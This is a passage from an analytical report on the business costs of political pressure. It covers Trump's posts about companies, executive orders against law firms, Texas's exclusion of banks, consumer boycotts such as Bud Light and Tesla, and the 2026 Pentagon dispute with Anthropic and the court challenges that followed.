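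Trump also often commented on companies that were already in trouble. If a factory closure lowers a share price on Tuesday and Trump attacks the company on Wednesday, a daily event study may count part of the reaction to the closure as a reaction to the attack. Machus, Mestel and Theissen (2022), in *Heroes, just for one day*, looked for this problem in 99 events involving 39 companies. They found an average abnormal return of −0.6% on the day of a negative post, but prices were already falling in the two days before it. Ge and colleagues had also found related news before 19 of their 34 events.

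To separate a post's effect from that of other news, Machus and colleagues examined minute-by-minute share prices around 29 posts published during trading hours. The share price fell by an average of 0.21% in the minute of a critical post, and the loss grew to about 0.4% within half an hour. Other news is unlikely to arrive in the same minute, so this is probably the best available estimate of the effect of the post alone. But it comes from only 11 critical posts, and the daily data show signs that prices soon recovered.

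Individual companies' shares sometimes fell much further. Ingram (2017), in *Here's What a Trump Tweet Does to a Company's Share Price*, reported that Lockheed Martin's shares dropped more than 5% in December 2016 after Trump attacked the cost of its F-35 fighter, but closed only about 2.5% down. Ingram also described a Wall Street Journal index of 12 companies that Trump had criticised or praised, which had risen 32.5%. That rise is weak evidence that the companies he attacked recovered, because the whole market had risen by more than 25% and the index included Apple, whose shares had gained over 40%.

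There is less evidence on posts from the second term. JPMorgan's analysts studied 126 posts on sensitive topics and found that only about 10% had moved markets, according to StratNews Global's *Trump 2.0*. The analysts looked at whole markets, so their count doesn't show that a company named in a post is safe. Straight Arrow News' *The market largely ignores Trump’s posts. These are the exceptions* reports a large move in one company's shares. American Eagle rose 20% in August 2025 after Trump wrote that its jeans were "flying off the shelves".

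### The threat to Elon Musk's contracts

On June 5, 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, Trump wrote that ending Musk's government subsidies and contracts would be the easiest way to save money in the federal budget. Tesla's shares fell about 14% that day, a loss of roughly $150 billion in market value. The S&P 500 fell about 0.5%, so even if Tesla's shares moved twice as much as the market, the market's decline would account for only about one percentage point of the fall. The other 13 points are about twelve times the two-day loss Brans and Scholtens measured after negative posts.

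Investors could easily imagine this threat becoming policy. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, held most of the contracts, but Tesla benefited from tax credits for electric car buyers, sold emissions credits to other carmakers and needed regulators to accept its driverless taxis. A small change in the odds of losing such support can justify a large fall in the share price. If losing it would halve a company's value, a rise of 20 percentage points in the chance of losing it should lower the share price by 10%.

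Some of the fall probably had other causes. Tesla's shares had risen steeply after the 2024 election, partly because investors expected Musk's closeness to Trump to help the company, and the quarrel ended that hope whether or not Trump cancelled anything. Daily prices can't separate the effect of losing that hope from the effect of Trump's threat. The shares regained most of the loss within a week as the quarrel cooled. Trump did not carry out his threat, and the government kept buying from SpaceX. Congress did end the $7,500 tax credit for electric cars that September, but that change was in the bill before the quarrel and applied to every carmaker.

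### Executive orders against law firms

In early 2025 Trump signed executive orders against large law firms with ties to people he considered enemies. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, suspended their lawyers' security clearances and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued. Paul Weiss, also targeted by an order, settled in March 2025 by offering $40 million in free legal services, and eight other firms later pledged $900 million, according to Strom's (2026) *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*.

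The firms that settled had reason to be afraid. Above the Law's *An Apologist for Law Firm Capitulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical managing partner whose lawyers might lose their clearances and be unable to enter federal courthouses, and whose clients might lose government contracts. Even if clients stayed loyal, litigators barred from those courthouses couldn't represent them there.

Settling also had a low direct cost. The nine firms pledged an average of about $104 million each, in lawyers' time rather than cash. Kirkland & Ellis, one of the nine, had 4,145 lawyers who brought in an average of about $2.5 million each in 2025, according to Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out* (2026). That is about $10.6 billion in revenue, so an average pledge would cost the firm about 1% of one year's total.

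The firms that sued do not seem to have lost much revenue either. Susman Godfrey's revenue per lawyer rose 20.4% in 2025, against 8.7% across the hundred highest-earning US firms. The firm earns part of its income from shares of its clients' winnings, so its growth may have come more from a few cases than from its stand against Trump. *Jenner and Block Sees Another Double-Digit Growth Year in Revenue, Profit*, an article on Jenner & Block's website, reports similar success. But three firms that settled also beat the average, with revenue per lawyer rising 12.1% at Skadden, 10.8% at Kirkland and 10.0% at Paul Weiss.

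Profits grew somewhat less at the firms that settled. *The 20 Most Prestigious Law Firms In America (2025)* (Lat, 2025) names six of these firms, and five of them are among the ten most profitable firms ranked by LawFuel, a legal news site. Profit per equity partner (a partner who owns part of the firm) rose by an average of 16% at those five and 24% at the other five, which had made no deal. Excluding Wachtell, where it rose 34%, the average for firms without a deal is 21%. A list of the most profitable firms also leaves out any firm that had a disastrous year, so the gap is only weak evidence that settling hurt profits.

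Revenue per lawyer rises when lawyers leave and their work stays with the firm, so it can hide a loss of lawyers. Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2025) put the average fall in headcount at 4.9% for the nine firms that settled, 2.8% for five targeted firms that did not, and 1.7% for the hundred largest firms. Much of the difference comes from A&O Shearman, which shrank by 10%, and Cadwalader, which shrank by 11%. Without them, the average fall among the firms that settled is about 3.3%. Perkins Coie, which sued, lost 8% of its lawyers, the same share as Paul Weiss, which settled. Milbank and Simpson Thacher also settled, but they grew.

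The damage is clearest at Paul Weiss. Strom reported that more than 260 lawyers left in the year after its deal, 70% more than in the year before, and that its hiring fell by about a quarter. One of the lawyers who left, the former US Attorney Damian Williams, joined Jenner & Block and praised that firm's willingness to fight. Paul Weiss was the first firm to settle and had presented itself as a defender of civil liberties, so it had more reputation to lose than the firms that followed. Its experience is more like that of a company that breaks a well-known promise than that of one that never made any.

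Some clients also preferred firms that had not signed deals. Lawyers at Morgan Stanley made clear that they wanted to hire such firms, according to Best Law Firms' *How Law Firms Respond to Executive Orders May Cost Them Clients*. Demand Justice, a campaign group opposed to the settlements, cites a New York Times report that Microsoft moved work from Simpson Thacher to Jenner & Block. But these are individual cases, and Simpson Thacher's profits still rose 12%. In the ABA Journal's *Some want to leave law firms with White House agreements*, a legal recruiter said that fewer partners were changing firms over the orders than one might expect, and that partners cared more about their clients' needs than about ideology.

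None of these figures measures the harm the orders would have done in full force, because four district courts struck them down. Morgan (2026), in *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, credits those rulings with sparing the firms the sanctions. The firms that sued paid for litigation and went through some months of uncertainty, but they might have fared much worse under slower or more deferential judges. The government argued its appeal in May 2026. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought one of the government's better chances was to revive the part about security clearances.

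The dispute harmed people who had no say in it. A lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that large firms had stopped taking new cases from the centre because of "messaging from the White House", Strom reported. Most large firms had neither sued nor settled, but Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* suggests that the orders frightened them as well. If so, Trump changed the behaviour of many firms by punishing a few, even though he lost in court. An AI company that sees a rival lose government work over a use restriction could decide never to adopt one, and studies of the punished company would not measure that effect.

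### Texas and the banks

Texas offers the closest measured case of a government excluding suppliers over a policy commitment. After mass shootings in 2017 and 2018, Citigroup stopped lending to firearms retailers that skipped background checks or sold guns to people under 21, and other large banks adopted similar policies. Many banks had also begun to limit lending to oil and gas companies. In September 2021 Texas barred its cities, counties and school districts from contracting with banks that restricted business with either industry.

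The laws mattered most in the bond market, where local governments borrow through underwriters, the banks that buy new bonds and resell them to investors. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) found that five underwriters left Texas: Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity Capital Markets. Together they had handled about 35% of the state's municipal debt.

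Garrett and Ivanov used difference-in-differences to compare borrowers that had relied heavily on the five banks with borrowers that had not. The school district of Pflugerville, near Austin, had historically placed 70% of its bonds through them, while the district of Mesquite, near Dallas, had never used them. Borrowing costs rose by up to 0.41 percentage points for borrowers that had raised most of their money through the banks that left. An increase of that size adds $410,000 of interest a year on a $100 million bond issue. These borrowers also received fewer bids in public auctions, which suggests the remaining banks faced less competition and could charge more.

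Garrett and Ivanov estimated that Texas borrowers would pay $300 million to $500 million in extra interest, which local taxpayers have to cover, on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months. The state's comptroller, Glenn Hegar, called such studies "erroneous and fundamentally flawed" because interest rates and many other factors also affect borrowing costs, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Texas and Oklahoma Anti-ESG Laws Defended Amid Attacks* (2024). But higher interest rates affected both groups of borrowers, so they can't easily explain why costs rose more for one of them. Garrett and Ivanov also found that the two groups' borrowing costs had moved together for the five years before the laws, and that a comparison with similar borrowers in other states did not explain the gap.

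The banks also lost business, though probably not enough to threaten them. Texas governments raise about $50 billion a year, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Texas Tax*. If underwriters earn $5 for every $1,000 of bonds, the five banks' 35% share was worth roughly $88 million a year combined, while the largest of them earn tens of billions in annual profit. Texas had also been a small part of their work, with 7.7% of their auction bids submitted there, compared with 21.1% for the banks that stayed. Even so, Citigroup tried several times to return, and in April 2022 it underwrote a $1.2 billion deal for Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport.

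A government that excludes a supplier also harms itself, especially when there are few good substitutes. Losing five of the 62 underwriters that bid in Texas was enough to raise prices, and far fewer companies supply the most capable AI models. But the harm to the government gives a supplier little protection if the officials who exclude it don't have to pay the extra cost, as Texas lawmakers did not.

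### What makes an attack costly

Ge and colleagues found that Trump's posts about companies in the year before the 2016 election had no detectable effect on their share prices. Polls at the time suggested that he would lose, and a candidate cannot tax a company or cancel its government orders. Investors seem to treat a president's anger mainly as a sign of what the government will do, so how much a threat lowers a company's share price depends on how often earlier threats have led to action. The small losses of Trump's first term may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a threat in 2026, because he has since signed executive orders against law firms and told federal agencies to stop using an AI supplier.

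How much a company loses depends as much on its reliance on government as on whether action follows the attack. In February 2017, Trump attacked Nordstrom in a post after it dropped his daughter's fashion line, but its shares rose after a brief dip. Ge and colleagues suggested that a department store has little to fear because it doesn't rely on government contracts or bailouts, though they offered this as an anecdote and had too few events to test it. Contracts are also an incomplete measure of dependence, because a company with no government customers may still need permits, export licences or a merger approval, and officials can delay any of these without announcing a punishment.

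The reactions of other customers are the hardest part of the loss to predict. The same Texas law applied to every public borrower, but the Dallas airport hired Citigroup and the small town of Anna declined to give the bank a $100 million bond deal, the Texas Observer reported. A cautious official gains little by hiring a supplier whose legal position is doubtful, and may take the blame if the deal goes wrong. The disclosure rule in the law-firm orders could have had a similar effect on government contractors. They could still have hired the firms, but they would have had to disclose it to the administration.

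Law firms are unusually exposed to this kind of fear. Bloomberg Law's *When Trump Calls Out Your Law Firm, Pay Attention to the Vibes* points out that ethics rules bar non-compete agreements, so partners can leave at once and take their clients with them. A few departures can then persuade others that the firm is failing. An AI company in California is partly in the same position, because state law also lets its researchers join a rival. But its shareholders can only sell their shares, not withdraw the money they invested, so a well-funded company can wait longer for a court ruling than a law firm with frightened partners.

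## What political boycotts cost and when the losses last

Customers can punish a company without a government's help, and no court can overrule them. But a boycott does serious damage only if many people keep avoiding the same product, and most people return to their old habits. The best-known exception began in April 2023, when the beer brand Bud Light ran a social media promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Prominent conservatives called for a boycott, and the brand was still losing sales three years later.

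### Why Bud Light did not recover

Jura Liaukonyte, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu used the purchase records of 150,000 US households to compare Bud Light's sales after the promotion with its sales and seasonal pattern in 2021 and 2022 (*Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, Harvard Business Review, 2024). Over the first three months, sales were about 28% lower overall, about 32% lower in mostly Republican counties and 22% lower in mostly Democratic ones.

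In the last quarter of 2023, sales were still 32% below their earlier level. The gap between the two groups of counties had narrowed because sales in Democratic counties had kept falling. Liaukonyte and her colleagues thought retailers and distributors were the likely reason. As sales fell, shops gave Bud Light less space and bars removed its taps, so shoppers with no opinion about the boycott saw the beer less often and bought less of it. Anger on the left may also have contributed. ABC News reported in May 2023 that some LGBTQ advocates saw the company's first response as a concession to the boycotters. County sales figures can't show how much of the later decline came from reduced availability and how much from this anger.

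Only 15% of Bud Light's loyal customers moved most of their beer spending to another brand in the first three months of the boycott, usually to Coors or Miller. Total sales fell by nearly twice that percentage, so much of the loss must have come from occasional buyers, or from loyal ones who bought less beer but kept Bud Light as their favourite.

*The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) summarises Aljoscha Janssen's study of what such households bought instead. Janssen, of Singapore Management University, compared 585 households that had bought at least 18 litres of Bud Light in both 2021 and 2022 with groups that included 5,130 households loyal to other light beers. After the boycott began, the Bud Light households cut their monthly purchases of it by 34% to 37%, or about 160 fluid ounces (roughly thirteen cans). They bought 70 to 90 ounces more of other beer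 a month and no more wine or spirits. Rival brewers therefore gained only about half of what Bud Light lost, and the households' total alcohol purchases fell by 5.5% to 7.5%.

Janssen's comparison also accounts for any general decline in beer drinking, unlike a comparison with the brand's own past. The two methods give similar results, so a shrinking beer market probably explains little of the loss.

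A decline specific to Bud Light is harder to rule out. Mittal (2023), in *Bud Light Is Still Sinking. Here's Why it Really Lost its Crown*, called the Mulvaney promotion "merely a triggering event" for a brand that was already weak. Bud Light had come sixth of eight beers in one blind tasting and 22nd of 28 in another, and customer satisfaction with its parent company had fallen from 84 in 2019 to 79 in 2022. But most of that drop had occurred by 2020, and the 2022 score was only one point below the industry average. Such a gradual decline doesn't explain why sales in one week of May 2023 were almost 25% lower than a year before. Mittal's evidence does help explain why so few customers came back, because someone who tries Coors Light in protest and finds it just as good has no reason to return once the anger has passed.

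The Marketing Accountability Standards Board, an industry body, argues in *The Bud Light "Brand Divorce" Part 4* that a company can often end a boycott by meeting its demands, but Bud Light's former customers weren't demanding anything, so the company had nothing to concede. Its share of US store beer sales fell from over 10% in February 2023 to 6.5% in July 2024, according to Fortune's *Bud Light, the former king of beer sales, has slipped to third* (2024). Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, cites an estimate that Bud Light's volume in 2026 is another 19.6% below its 2024 level. The boycott itself is probably no longer driving customers away, but less advertising and less shelf space could keep sales falling even after people have forgotten what started the decline.

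The parent company, Anheuser-Busch, had other beers to sell, and by September 2025 one of them, Michelob Ultra, had overtaken Bud Light by volume. An AI company that sells every product under one name has no second brand to offer customers who leave the first.

### A buycott that lasted three weeks

In 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, which sells groceries mainly to Latino customers, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott and Trump's supporters for a buycott. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that the buycott had a much larger effect. Total sales briefly rose by 22%, according to INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?*, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties within two weeks. After the third week the increase was no longer noticeable.

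Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) reported that first-time buyers accounted for 16.9% of Goya's sales. These buyers lived mostly in heavily Republican areas and did not go on buying Goya's products, perhaps because they had bought a few cans to make a point and had not used them. A modest boycott in heavily Democratic counties outlasted the buycott, continuing for up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily. Goya's Latino customers, who lean Democratic, did not significantly reduce their purchases. In a published comment on the study, Bronnenberg and Dube (2022) called the near absence of a boycott effect among these core customers surprising.

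Goya was partly lucky in what it sells. Liaukonyte and her colleagues saw more political switching in canned beans, where brands are easy to substitute, than in Goya's distinctive spice blends. Goya also had defenders. Bud Light lacked them, which Axios attributed to a statement by the head of Anheuser-Busch's US business that rallied neither side. Even so, the buycott did little for Goya after the month in which it happened. A company that loses steady customers and gains enthusiastic new ones can look unharmed for several weeks and still be worse off by the end of the year.

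### Tesla's lost buyers

Tesla's shareholders lost heavily for a day when Elon Musk quarrelled with Trump in June 2025. By then, Musk's polarising public conduct had probably been driving customers away for more than two years. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) compared monthly new-car registrations in Democratic and Republican counties from March 2020 to April 2025. They dated the start of the effect to October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

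Gillingham and colleagues measured how much the trend in Tesla sales changed after October 2022. They couldn't use an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate because Democratic and Republican counties had not been on parallel trends. Democrats' preference for Teslas had already been growing faster than Republicans'. Instead, they compared an imaginary county where everyone votes Democratic with one where everyone votes Republican. The difference in monthly Tesla sales between the two had been growing by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. After October 2022 it shrank by about 0.05 a month, so the trend had changed by roughly 0.2. Thirty months later, that adds up to about six fewer Teslas a month for every 10,000 vehicles in the Democratic county. The trend for other electric and hybrid cars rose by almost exactly the same amount, which suggests that nearly every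 lost Tesla buyer went to a competitor.

Gillingham and colleagues' second method subtracts sales of other electric and hybrid cars from Tesla's, to cancel out Democrats' growing preference for electric cars in general. This counts each lost buyer twice, as a missing Tesla and as an extra rival car, so they halved the result. The two methods give estimates of 1.02 million and 1.26 million lost Tesla sales over the whole period, or 67% and 83% of what the company sold.

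Industry analysts doubted those totals. Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) pointed out that Tesla's US sales peaked at about 671,000 in 2023. The estimates imply that without Musk's political activity, Tesla would have sold more than a million cars a year in the United States, at least 50% more than in its best year. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have made that many cars.

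It is harder to know whether enough people would have bought the cars. The first method assumes that Democrats' enthusiasm for Tesla would have kept growing in a straight line for another two and a half years. The second assumes that, without Musk's politics, Democrats and Republicans would have changed their minds about Tesla and its rivals in the same way. But Tesla's models were ageing while other carmakers brought out new ones. If Democrats, who buy more electric cars, paid more attention to those new models, some of the loss had nothing to do with Musk. The evidence that his politics reduced Tesla's sales is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many sales it lost.

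Tesla's losses also grew with time, whereas Goya's gains and losses both faded. Musk kept making political news with his changes at Twitter, his role in the 2024 election campaign and his job in Trump's administration. In NBC's polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025.

Republicans grew to like Musk much more over the same period, but they did not make up for the lost customers. In a March 2025 survey that Gillingham and colleagues cite, 71% of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't own a Tesla or wouldn't consider one. Only 3% of Republican voters said Musk had attracted them to the car, and 7% said he had put them off it. People may buy a cheap product such as a tin of beans to support a chief executive, but few will buy an electric car they don't otherwise want.

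### The price of giving way

Target, a large US retail chain, twice retreated from a position after political pressure. In May 2023 it removed some LGBTQ Pride Month displays from its shops after conservative anger and threats to its staff, and then faced a second backlash from LGBTQ groups. Comparable sales, which leave out newly opened shops, fell 5.4% that quarter, CBS News reported. Target's executives mainly blamed the economy. They said the backlash was enough to affect results but did not say how much of the decline it caused, according to OPB's *Target says backlash against LGBTQ+ Pride merchandise hurt sales* (2023).

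The second retreat gives clearer evidence. On January 24, 2025, four days after Trump's inauguration, Target announced that it was cutting back its diversity programmes, which it had promoted for years. Visits to its shops had been 5% to 11.8% higher than a year earlier. They were 4% lower in the first full week after the announcement and 8.6% lower the week after that, Fortune (2025) reported from location data. Visits to Walmart, which had also cut back its programmes but faced a weaker campaign, were down 2.7% and 2.9% in those weeks. Visits rose at Costco, which had kept its programme despite pressure from shareholders and 19 Republican attorneys general.

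Visits to Target were down from a year earlier by 9% in February, 6.5% in March and 3.3% in April, according to later figures in Fortune (2025). February 2024 had an extra day, which could account for about three points of the February fall. Even so, the largest fall came before the best-known boycott, a 40-day Lent campaign launched by Jamal Bryant, the pastor of an Atlanta megachurch. Many customers seem to have left without anyone organising them.

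Axios (2025) reported that Target's comparable sales fell 3.8% in the first quarter of 2025. According to Grocery Dive, Brian Cornell, then the chief executive, cited the reaction to the company's diversity changes, weak consumer confidence and tariffs, and said that nobody could reliably estimate the effect of each. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, thought the boycott had probably hurt sales but was not the main problem, because they had been slumping since long before it.

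The organisers ended the boycott in March 2026 and claimed victory, pointing to Target's pledge to complete a $2 billion investment in Black-owned businesses. According to Axios' *Boycott over Target's diversity pullback ends, activists say* (2026), Target replied that this was an existing commitment and that it had reversed no policy. By November the company had a new chief executive and three straight quarters of growth. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Target reports strongest quarterly sales gain in five years*, attributes the growth to new products, faster delivery and price cuts. Comparable sales in the latest quarter were 5.6% higher than a year earlier, but they had fallen 2.7% the year before that, so they were less than 3% above their level of two years earlier, before allowing for inflation.

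Giving way cost Target sales, probably a few percent for about a year. Costco's experience is weak evidence that Target would have lost less by holding firm, since Costco has different shoppers and had never reversed itself in public. Sales figures also omit some benefits Target may have gained by retreating, such as avoiding a federal investigation.

### How most controversies end

The boycotts of Bud Light, Tesla and Target are famous because they are unusual. *Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News* (Dube, Lee and Wang, 2026) found no significant change, on average, in shop visits after bad news about a retailer's environmental, social or governance record. Visits fell in places where people care most about such issues and rose where they care least, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Even among the most concerned customers, visits returned to normal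 within six weeks.

A study of more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020 found that visits often changed by less than one a day per shop after news of a controversy, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more* (2026). Wang advised companies to wait out protests. But most of these news stories never led to an organised boycott, and many shoppers presumably never heard of them. When national or global media carried a story, the average customer reacted negatively. The results show that controversies rarely become costly, but they are weaker evidence of what a widely known one costs.

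Research on products rather than shops has found larger effects. *Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026), which uses barcode-level sales data, reports that negative environmental and social news significantly reduces demand. Chicago Booth describes research in which sales were still declining six months after a scandal. Both results are compatible with unchanged shop visits, because shoppers can switch shampoo brands without leaving the supermarket, while switching supermarkets may mean driving to another town.

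Conway and Boxell (2024), in *Consuming Values*, studied the more relevant case of companies that take a side. They tracked card spending around 117 controversial stances, using records that cover about a fifth of US consumption, and inferred people's views from their donations to political groups and charities. After the best-known stances, donors who agreed spent 19% more at the company over the next month, while donors who disagreed spent 11% less. Both effects were smaller but still present a year later.

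These two figures suggest that the effect of a stance on sales depends heavily on who a company's customers are. Suppose every customer either agrees or disagrees with the stance and reacts as strongly as the donors did. A company whose sales divide evenly between the two groups would gain 4% (half of 19% minus half of 11%). If 80% of its sales went to people who disagree, it would lose 5%. It would break even if about 37% of sales went to people who agree.

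Real customers probably react less than donors do. Conway and Boxell found that companies tend to take stances their customers and employees already share, so their average result, a gain in revenue, is a poor guide for a company that takes an unpopular position or is drawn into a dispute. The result is still evidence against the idea that taking a political position always loses money.

### What makes a loss last

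Whether customers have a close substitute probably matters most. Bud Light drinkers could switch to a beer that tasted as good and cost no more, but Goya's customers could not easily replace its spices. Tesla had few serious rivals in 2020 and many more by 2025, which may be one reason its losses grew.

How visibly people use a product also affects whether they boycott it. Among people who drank Bud Light before the controversy, those who mostly drank in company were more likely to stop drinking it than those who mostly drank in private. Cars are even more visible, and some Tesla owners put stickers on theirs reading "I bought this car before I knew Elon was crazy".

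Liaukonyte told WHQR (2025) that the first question is who a brand's core customers are and whether its stance conflicts with their views. A company whose customers are mostly on one political side is safe while it agrees with them but very exposed if it opposes them, as Tesla was. Bud Light sold about equally well on both sides, so almost any stance would have offended many of its customers. But Goya's core customers leaned Democratic and stayed after its chief executive praised Trump, so a conflict of views isn't enough to drive customers away when they have other reasons to buy.

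A company that satisfies neither side also loses the customers who might have defended it. Bud Light and Target both ended up in this position by backing away from something they had just done or long promoted. Tesla did not back away, but if the estimates are even roughly right, it lost more than either of them because its new admirers did not want its cars.

The length of the controversy matters too. Goya's involved little more than one remark, while Musk gave people new reasons to be angry every few months. Bud Light probably kept its story in the news longer by responding late and putting the managers responsible on leave.

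### Which conditions hold for an AI company

An AI company that sells mainly to businesses, as Anthropic does, has close substitutes. A software developer can often switch to another laboratory's model within days, though a large customer may need months to repeat its tests and security reviews. Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, when a competitor had a strong new model, which suggests that business customers switch when they see a reason to.

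Few AI customers have a political reason to switch suppliers, because other people rarely see which one they use. A bank's customers rarely know which model reads their documents, so the bank earns no approval by switching and risks little embarrassment by staying. Consumer subscriptions are more exposed, as the 2026 campaign to quit ChatGPT showed, although people mostly use chatbots alone. A government could order businesses to disclose which AI suppliers they use, much as Trump's orders against law firms required contractors to disclose whether they had hired those firms.

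Unlike beer drinkers, business customers divide more by how much they depend on the government than by political party. A defence contractor may privately admire a use restriction and still drop the supplier that insists on it. AI companies also can't expect much of the extra buying by sympathetic customers that offsets losses for many consumer companies, because a business that approves of a supplier's principles has no reason to buy more computing than it needs. If an AI company earned 20% of its revenue from government contractors of similar size and a quarter of them left, it would lose 5% of its revenue, and goodwill among its other customers would replace little of it.

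Anthropic has displeased both sides. In 2026 the president attacked it for its restrictions, and more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling it unsafe. But most of those critics were not deciding whether to buy Claude, and the company had not retreated on the two military exceptions. Bud Light and Target each angered a second group of customers by backing down. If Anthropic accepted all lawful uses now, it would risk the same reaction from the consumers and employees who had supported its refusal, and officials still might not trust it again.

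Bud Light's loss of shelf space may be the closest parallel. When shops gave its space to other beers, it lost drinkers in Democratic counties. Many businesses buy Claude through the large cloud providers, which also sell competing models and hold their own government contracts. If one of those providers stopped offering Claude to protect its contracts, Anthropic would similarly lose customers who had no view on the dispute.

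## The US government's actions against Anthropic and the court rulings

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and used it under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years before the Pentagon called the company a threat. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

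Anthropic had given these customers a looser usage policy than its commercial one. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

### The demand for all lawful uses

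In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract terms. On January 9 Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's rivals too.

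Pentagon officials argued that the boundaries of mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry are unclear, and that the military can't argue over individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*. As an example, Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 4 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Commanders would struggle to plan an operation that depended on such a call. On surveillance, Amodei mainly argued that AI makes possible things that existing law does not address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

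An anonymous source told Axios that Michael was still offering Anthropic a deal by phone when Hegseth announced the designation. The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from data brokers. Agencies can often buy such data legally, so if the source is right, Anthropic's surveillance exception covered some legal practices too. Critics had said it covered only things that were already illegal.

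Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

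### Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the formal notice

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a military contract from selling Claude or from renting computers to Anthropic.

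The formal notice Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. It excluded the company from supplying products or services for the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that this matched the company's earlier reading of the law, under which contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon contracts.

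The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on all commercial activity. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and at a hearing in March a government lawyer declined to accept a court order against that part of the post. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still enforce the ban by quietly declining to hire contractors that ignored it. Several law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

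Agencies with no military role also acted within days. The Treasury, the housing finance regulator and the government's personnel office all stopped using Claude, and State Department officials told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

### OpenAI's replacement contract

Axios reported that the Pentagon turned to OpenAI the same day, even though OpenAI had similar red lines and technical safeguards to enforce them. OpenAI later amended the contract to state that the military would not intentionally use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo that leaked on March 4, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone the next day.

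OpenAI's contract is only modest evidence that the government had a motive beyond objecting to Anthropic's terms. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses and relied on existing law and its own safeguards, while Anthropic wanted two prohibitions that would hold whatever the law allowed. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI the same limits, the limits alone can't explain why it punished Anthropic, but officials who mainly objected to a supplier having a veto could still accept OpenAI's terms and reject Anthropic's.

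### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's formal determination of March 3 rested on two laws, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.) Congress wrote the older law, 10 USC 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military networks through their suppliers. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" could sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or "otherwise subvert" it. Anthropic challenged the designation under this law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post, in a federal trial court in northern California.

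The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 USC 4713. Its definition is similar but uses "otherwise manipulate" instead of the older law's "otherwise subvert". According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to an exclusion under this act, and a company has 60 days to file one. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

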